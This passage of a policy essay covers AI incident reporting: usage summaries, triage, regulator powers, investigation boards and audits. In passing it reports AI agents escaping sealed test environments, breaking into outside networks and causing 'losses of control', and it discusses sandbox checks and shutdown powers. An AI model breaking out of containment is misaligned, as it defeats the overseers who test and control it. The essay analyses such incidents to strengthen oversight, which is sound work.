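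The form is partly to blame for this, along with the platforms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that over 99.8% of records refer to the platform's own terms and not to any law. Yet most of the form's 17 categories describe types of harm, and many platform rules concern other things, such as who may open a seller's account. The catch-all category also lists nudity and age restrictions among its examples, which overlap with the more specific categories. A platform that wants to avoid a wrong answer will reasonably choose the catch-all. Ranucci and colleagues propose a compulsory field for the type of rule broken. They also used a language model to classify the platforms' terms, and it chose the catch-all most often. The model agreed poorly with a human reader, though, so their reading of the form is the stronger evidence.

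### Whether regulators use the database

The published cases give little sign that the database leads to investigations. The Commission imposed the first DSA fine, €120 million, on X in December 2025. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission's evidence came from requests for information, independent studies, expert interviews and its own tests. The case is not a fair test of the database, because it concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, none of which appears in moderation records.

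On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. This case is a better test because moderation records have a category for scams and so could have helped. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists its sources as public external evidence, Meta's answers to questions, and complaints forwarded by Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It does not mention the database. The Commission keeps most of its evidence confidential, so staff may still have consulted the database. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025) criticises this confidentiality.

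Outsiders have used the records more visibly. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million records, concludes that the database lets researchers and campaigners take part in oversight despite its faults. Much of what they have found so far concerns those faults, and the European Commission seems to be paying attention to them. On 2 December 2026 it talked with platforms and national regulators about data quality, category labels and inconsistencies, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

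An AI usage report could avoid most of these problems if it had a few compulsory fields with exact definitions and the regulator's system rejected impossible entries. Estimating what share of conversations involves a particular use doesn't require billions of individual records. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would measure a 5% share to within about 0.14 percentage points.

### Summarising conversations without reading them

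Developers already produce such figures about their own products. Anthropic's method, which it described in *Clio* (2024), works in six steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes short notes on it, such as the topic and the task, leaving out personal details.
2. Software converts the notes into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
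3. A model reads a sample of notes from each group, along with contrasting notes from other groups, and writes a title and summary.
4. Software deletes groups with too few conversations or users. The minimum might be 50 conversations.
5. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale of one to five, and software discards the poor ones.
6. A model sorts the remaining groups into broader categories, which staff can browse.

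These safeguards are not perfect, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports that private information can still leak through them.

Anthropic used the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) to match millions of conversations to the US government's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. Computing tasks accounted for about 37% of the conversations. Users handed a task over to the model in 43% of conversations and worked on it with the model in the other 57%, a split that roughly measures autonomy. For many questions, analysing large groups of conversations gave similar results to analysing individual ones, so a regulator might need only group-level data.

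OpenAI published a comparable study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025. Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David Deming and colleagues drew a random sample of about a million conversations, removed personal details with software and had models sort the messages into categories, so no researcher read them. To test the sorting, the team compared the models' labels with people's labels on a public set of chatbot conversations. By mid-2025 about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and only 4% were about programming.

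The gap between 4% and 37% probably reflects different customers, since programmers favoured Claude. But OpenAI counted messages and Anthropic counted conversations, and the two companies used different lists of tasks. A regulator that wanted to compare developers would have to set the categories itself.

### What a regulator could check

A regulator could verify the method fairly easily. It could read the instructions given to the models and add invented conversations with known topics to see whether the software sorts them correctly. An independent auditor could take a random sample of conversations on the developer's premises and have people relabel them. The regulator could also check total volume against the developer's computing bills, customer invoices and server records, which should all rise and fall with usage.

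It is harder to tell whether the developer included everything. Both studies covered consumer accounts and left out business customers, who run many of the agents with access to valuable systems. Some businesses also have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations, so the developer could report how much those businesses used its models but not what for. The report also wouldn't cover open models that people run on their own machines.

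The privacy safeguards can also hide dangerous use. If 30 people were using a model to plan attacks on water systems, step 4 would delete the group because it was too small. Usage summaries describe common behaviour, so a regulator has to rely on incident reports and the developer's own monitoring to find rare and dangerous behaviour. Summaries also can't show what someone did with an answer after closing the chat.

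### Privacy, secrecy and cost

The most serious objection to usage reports is that governments could use them to watch citizens. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and politics. A government that received a seemingly harmless total for "health questions" might next ask for totals on abortion or immigration, and then for the names. Aggregation protects individuals only as long as the law forbids officials to ask for more. A statute should therefore fix the list of categories, set a minimum group size and bar the regulator from obtaining identifiable conversations through usage reports. Police who want a particular person's messages should have to get a warrant, as they would for e-mail.

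Trade secrets are a weaker but reasonable objection, because a breakdown by sector would show competitors where a company is growing. Kolt and colleagues would restrict deployment information to government and let a developer share some of it with only the agencies that need it. Publishing industry totals could still reveal a company's figures, because if two companies dominate a sector, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

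The analysis is cheap. Anthropic estimated in the Clio paper that a run over 100,000 conversations cost about $50. The staff who define categories, check samples and answer questions would cost much more, but still little for a frontier developer. These costs would be a heavier burden for a small firm that runs one chatbot, which could report only its usage volume.

Reporting figures only on request would spare users and companies most of the intrusion, but officials without a baseline couldn't see that an incident rate had doubled and might never think to ask. A sensible compromise is for companies to file a few totals every quarter and keep the detailed breakdowns and samples on site, where an auditor can inspect them after an incident or an unexplained change. California's emergency office would need new powers to adopt this approach.

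## Reading, investigating and acting on reports

Accurate reports and a usage baseline do not enable oversight if the regulator does not act on them. NHTSA had a trooper's report linking a fatal crash to GM's ignition switch for years before the recall, but its staff did not understand what the report meant. A regulator has to sort reports, investigate some, check that companies fix the causes, and tell other companies what it learned. It should also periodically review whether it still needs everything it collects.

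### Receiving reports

When a report arrives, the regulator's system should send a dated receipt, reject impossible entries and look for other reports of the same event. The receipt proves when the company filed, and it starts the regulator's own deadlines.

California's law lets a company give its 24-hour notice of an imminent danger to any appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The company could therefore call a city police department, and the state's emergency office might not hear about the incident for another two weeks. Police forces need to know whom to pass such reports to, and the emergency office needs staff to take them on weekends.

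New York will at least know which large companies to expect reports from. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes a portal, opened on 10 November, where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The EEOC had no such register when it collected pay data. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents in New York but do not have to register, so they will not be on the list.

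### Triage

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a regulator receives 10,000 reports in a year and 100 of them are serious. Its screening process catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 serious reports and 495 others, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged reports are serious. If officials spend 20 hours on each flagged report, they need 11,700 hours, or about 6.5 full-time staff working 1,800 hours a year.

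The screen is fairly accurate, but minor reports outnumber serious ones by 99 to one, so even a small error rate on minor reports means that most flagged reports are minor. The table shows what happens if the regulator changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Serious reports flagged | Other reports flagged | Share that are serious | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% | 6.5 |
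| Screen catches 95% of serious reports | 95 | 495 | 16% | 6.6 |
| Screen wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest | 90 | 248 | 27% | 3.8 |
| Narrower trigger brings in 1,000 reports, including the same 100 serious ones | 90 | 45 | 67% | 1.5 |
| Someone reads each flagged report for half an hour first | 86 | 99 | 46% | 2.2 |

The last row shows the result if the quick read discards 80% of the minor reports and 5% of the serious ones. The quick read then saves about two-thirds of the work but loses four or five serious reports. A narrower trigger saves more work, but its drafters can't be sure that it will keep all the serious reports.

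The original screen also misses ten serious reports, and officials will struggle to find them by rereading the unflagged ones. If they reread a random 500 of the 9,415 unflagged reports, they have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, they would have to reread about 2,400. It takes less work to wait until a serious incident comes to light in some other way, such as through a lawsuit, and then check whether a report of it was already on file.

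Regulators need to judge a report's urgency separately from its importance. An agent that is still inside a hospital's network warrants a phone call within the hour. A flaw that the developer has already fixed can wait, though other developers may have the same flaw and it may matter more in the long run. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, similarly proposes that the UK respond quickly to major incidents and then investigate their root causes.

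*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on California's law, lists triage among the early design choices that will affect how the state manages AI risk for years. Triage matters early partly because officials can screen reports using only what the form asks for. They could do much of the sorting with three yes-or-no questions: whether the harm is continuing, whether the system reached anyone else's computers, and whether the company can stop it. California's form asks none of these, so an official has to look for the answers in a "short and plain statement".

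### The staff who receive AI reports

The California governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the emergency office to implement SB 53. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May recommended approving the proposal. The stated purpose of the funding is to set up the channels through which companies and the public file reports, and the agenda does not mention investigating those reports.

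An earlier agenda from the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review partly explains the small sum. Legislators amended the bill late, so the analysis of its costs left out the emergency office. The budget predates the Hugging Face attack. The office oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, whose Cal OES web page links to the reporting portal, so it can draw on other staff. California's Department of Justice was to get eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53, so the state planned to spend more than three times as much on enforcing the law as on receiving reports.

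At 20 hours each, two people could examine 180 reports a year. If ten developers each reported 80 losses of control, as in the earlier example, they could examine fewer than a quarter of the 800 reports. Grouping reports that share a cause would help a lot. But 20 hours might be enough only to question a company and read the logs of one short event, not to work out how 700 agents left a sealed test.

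New York's office is newer still. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment on 21 September, a little over three months before the first reports could arrive. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Large developers will pay for the oversight office in proportion to their size, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. That would protect the office from state budget cuts, but it would also give the companies a reason to lobby to keep its budget small.

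The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office employed more than 125 people. It does not seem to publish how many of them handle incident reports.

### Powers that a report should set off

A regulator that can only read reports has to take the company's word for what happened. In the Cruise case, NHTSA learned the truth because it could demand the video. An AI regulator needs the power to demand records, inspect the system, bring in independent investigators and order a fix.

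| Power | California's emergency office, under SB 53's reporting section | European Commission, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Demand records | No | Yes |
| Inspect the model | No | Yes, including its source code |
| Use independent investigators | No | May appoint experts to evaluate a model, but need not |
| Order a fix | No | Yes, and may restrict or withdraw a model |

California's attorney general can issue subpoenas and seek court orders, as in the case against OpenAI, but these powers come from other laws and take months to use.

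California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asked officials for advice on independent verifiers based in developers' laboratories, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the summer's losses of control. The advice came two months later. According to the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends expanding incident reporting, requiring companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would have to pass most of this, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

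A shutdown power needs a high threshold. In the triage example 85% of flagged reports are not serious, so orders that followed automatically from a flag would usually be mistakes, and turning off a public model would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that use it. A demand for records costs little by comparison and can follow from the report alone. A sensible sequence for an urgent report would be:

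1. Within a day, an official tells the company to preserve its records and asks whether the harm is continuing.
2. Within two weeks, the official obtains the logs and either opens an investigation or writes down why not, which NHTSA's managers often failed to do.
3. If the logs leave the cause unclear, the regulator inspects the system or appoints an outside investigator.
4. If the danger remains and the company will not act, the regulator orders a remedy. It should start with the narrowest one that would work, such as a halt to one kind of test.

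In an emergency, officials could skip to the fourth step, subject to quick court review. Making the first two steps compulsory matters most, because they then happen even if no one at the agency finds the report interesting.

### Finding causes and assigning fault

When an enforcement agency is investigating whether a company broke a rule, the company has good reason to answer through its lawyers and volunteer nothing. The United States therefore has a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), to explain transport accidents. It can subpoena evidence, but it can't fine anyone, write rules or order recalls. The companies involved can take part as technical advisers, though their lawyers and insurers can't, and federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

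The NTSB has already investigated a death involving an AI system. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the immediate cause, but also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. A company that wanted to avoid a similar crash would learn much more from the NTSB's report than from the prosecution.

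The board's weakness is that companies can ignore its recommendations. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, it recommended in September 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict driver assistance to the conditions it was designed for and monitor drivers' attention better. The other five replied, but in February 2020 the board's chairman said that Tesla still had not, after 881 days. Tesla strengthened its checks on drivers' attention across its fleet in December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation led to an Autopilot recall. The board reports that recipients act on more than four in five of its recommendations, but a regulator is still needed for the rest.

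The nearest equivalent for software was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into US officials' e-mail, and blamed the company's security culture. But the board could not compel evidence, and its members, some of whom worked for technology companies, served at the department's discretion. The department dismissed them all in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies.

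GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses, and points out that EU rules do not require one even when a company has notified the authorities. Without such a requirement, the company decides what investigators may look at, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. An investigation board for AI should set its own scope, have subpoena power, and be established by statute so that an official cannot quickly dismiss it.

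A separate board also fits Wei and Heim's finding that, in other industries, one system rarely serves both learning and accountability. Enforcers should still be able to get company records such as logs, which would exist without the inquiry. Engineers' interviews with the board and the board's conclusions could stay out of court.

The NTSB has about 400 staff, but an AI board could start much smaller. Five inquiries a year, each needing four people for six months, would take ten full-time investigators. Recruiting them may be harder than funding their salaries, because Wei and Heim describe incident investigation in AI as immature, and regulators compete with developers for the same people. Three people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to California's emergency office, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

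California could draw investigators from the independent verification organisations that it will certify under a new state law. Newsom's order requires officials to post the application criteria by May 2027. But an organisation that approved a developer's safeguards should not investigate why they failed.

### Confirming the fix and passing on the lesson

GovAI also recommends that developers produce plans to fix failures and that someone follow up to check that they carried them out. An absence of further incidents is only weak evidence that a fix worked. For example, Anthropic had three break-ins in about 141,000 tests. If it changed its test environment and then ran 10,000 more tests without a break-in, the result would mean very little, because at the old rate it would expect only 0.2 break-ins in that many tests. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not occurred in *n*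 trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Anthropic would therefore need about 141,000 tests without a break-in to be 95% confident that the rate was below its old level.

Testing the barrier directly is quicker. An inspector can sit at a machine inside the supposedly sealed environment and try twenty ways to reach the internet. The test takes a day, and the inspector can repeat it without notice six months later. It shows whether the company made the change it promised, though it does not prove that an agent won't find another way out.

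The regulator should then tell other developers. In 2026 they learned from the news, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. If OpenAI had been required to report the irregular activity it detected in May, and a regulator had sent other developers a short anonymous warning, Anthropic might have searched two months earlier.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to privately share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how they have used the agreement. A developer's own agent breaking into someone else's network doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, and the companies can withhold embarrassing lessons.

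Wei and Heim describe a more open model from engineering, in which a database notifies people of dam incidents in real time under guidelines that state, federal and industry engineers wrote together. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from pilots' reports. A similar newsletter about AI could describe what failed and how to check for it, and leave out the company's name and anything that would help an attacker.

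Regulators also need to respond to the companies and people who file reports. In 2006 Sue Evans and colleagues published a survey of doctors and nurses at six South Australian hospitals. The most common reason for not reporting incidents, cited by 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses, was that they never heard back. A lack of response may deter frontier developers less, because they have lawyers to make them file, but it would matter more for voluntary reports from users and small firms.

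### Who can check the regulator

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Some secrecy is justified, because a report may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, and companies will probably write more frankly if their competitors can't read it. But secrecy also protects the regulator from scrutiny, as it did with the FDA's hidden stapler reports.

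| Design | Who can check the regulator | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish each report, with some parts withheld | Anyone | The withheld parts, such as crash narratives |
| Publish anonymised totals | Anyone, roughly | Whether officials handled a particular report well |
| Keep reports secret but open them to an auditor | The auditor, every few years | Nothing in the files, but events that nobody reported |
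| Share reports among regulators | Other regulators | Often the agency's internal decisions |

California's emergency office is due to publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, but the statute limits them to incidents the office "reviewed" since the last summary, so unread reports would not appear. The office could easily add the number of reports it received, and readers could then compare that with the number reviewed. New York's first annual report is due in 2028, according to the Wikipedia copy on Kris Yotam's wiki, so the public may learn nothing official about the first year of its reports until that year is over.

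The emergency office does not have to show the reports themselves to legislators or other agencies, so an auditor is important. Much of the best evidence on whether regulators used the reports they received comes from auditors who could open the files: GAO on mortgage lending, an inspector general on the ignition switch, and the state comptroller on New York City's hiring law. California's State Auditor can examine confidential records at state agencies and could do the same for AI reports if legislators asked.

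Sharing reports among states would give regulators another easy way to check on the companies. A developer may have to report the same incident in California, New York and Illinois, and officials who compared the versions would notice if one left something out. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have for exchanging confidential information.

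The best compromise is probably delayed publication. The regulator would immediately publish the date, the type of incident and the status of the case. It would add the company's name and a factual account once the company had fixed the problem or six months had passed, whichever came first, unless the regulator could explain in writing why publication was still dangerous. Security researchers similarly often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public. Some companies would write more guarded reports if they expected publication, but this would matter less if the regulator could demand their logs.

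### An audit checklist

An auditor can check the regulator's own systems to find out in a few weeks whether anyone uses the reports. The figures below are for an invented agency that received 400 reports in a year.

| Measure | How to find it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports answered | Count replies that a person wrote, and leave out automatic receipts | 48 of 400 (12%) |
| Time to first action | Median days from filing to the first question, demand or visit | 74 days |
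| Cases begun | Read what each case file gives as its origin | 6, of which 2 began with a report |
| Decisions not to act | Share of closed reports with a written reason | 31% |
| Fixes confirmed | Share of promised fixes that someone outside the company tested | 3 of 40 |
| Fields never queried | Database logs, plus interviews with investigators | 14 of 30 |
| Known incidents missing | Search news, lawsuits and complaints, and see how many have a report | 9 of 25 have none |

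This agency could truthfully announce that it acknowledged every report and opened six investigations, but the checklist shows that it does little with the reports it collects. Still, the two cases may justify the whole scheme if one of them stopped something terrible, so the auditor should read both files in full.

Each figure becomes less reliable once staff know someone is watching it. An official can send all 400 companies a short reply, or close hard cases quickly to reduce the median. The auditor can guard against this by picking 20 reports at random and following each from arrival to outcome.

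### Ending fields that nobody uses

If 14 of 30 fields go unused for years, the regulator should drop or rewrite them. Each takes time to fill in, and a long form with many pointless questions encourages careless answers to the useful ones. SB 53's reporting section has no expiry or review clause. New York's new office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it may be able to fix a bad form without waiting for the legislature.

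Federal forms already have a kind of sunset clause. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, approval from the White House budget office lasts at most three years, and if it lapses, the agency can't penalise anyone for not filing. The review has not been rigorous. The EEO-1 was reapproved repeatedly even though the EEOC never produced a count of the cases it had started.

A clause that ends unused fields is also easy to abuse. An administration that dislikes a reporting duty can tell staff to stop looking at the data, wait three years, and then abolish the fields because nobody looked at them. This is a realistic worry. The CFPB has stopped using disparate impact, which makes the race and price fields in mortgage filings less useful to it, and the EEOC ended its workforce reports partly on the ground that their benefits were marginal. A drafter can make abuse harder:

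1. Every three years an auditor outside the agency, and not the agency itself, lists the fields that nobody used. Use by courts, states, journalists or researchers counts.
2. The agency must publish its reasons for keeping, rewriting or dropping each field on the list, and take comments.
3. A field stays in force until the agency has made that decision. Doing nothing must not end it.
4. A period does not count as unused if the agency had no staff to read the data or had told them not to.
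5. The agency can drop fields, but only the legislature can end the duty to report.

These protections will keep some useless questions on the form. That is acceptable for ten frontier developers, because each spends only a few minutes on a field, while a gap in the data is usually permanent. When a duty falls on thousands of small firms, the total burden is larger, and the drafter might let a field lapse unless the auditor finds a use for it. Some fields are also worth keeping through long periods of disuse. An agency may go ten years without needing to know whether an incident involved an unreleased model, and then need the answer for every report in its files.
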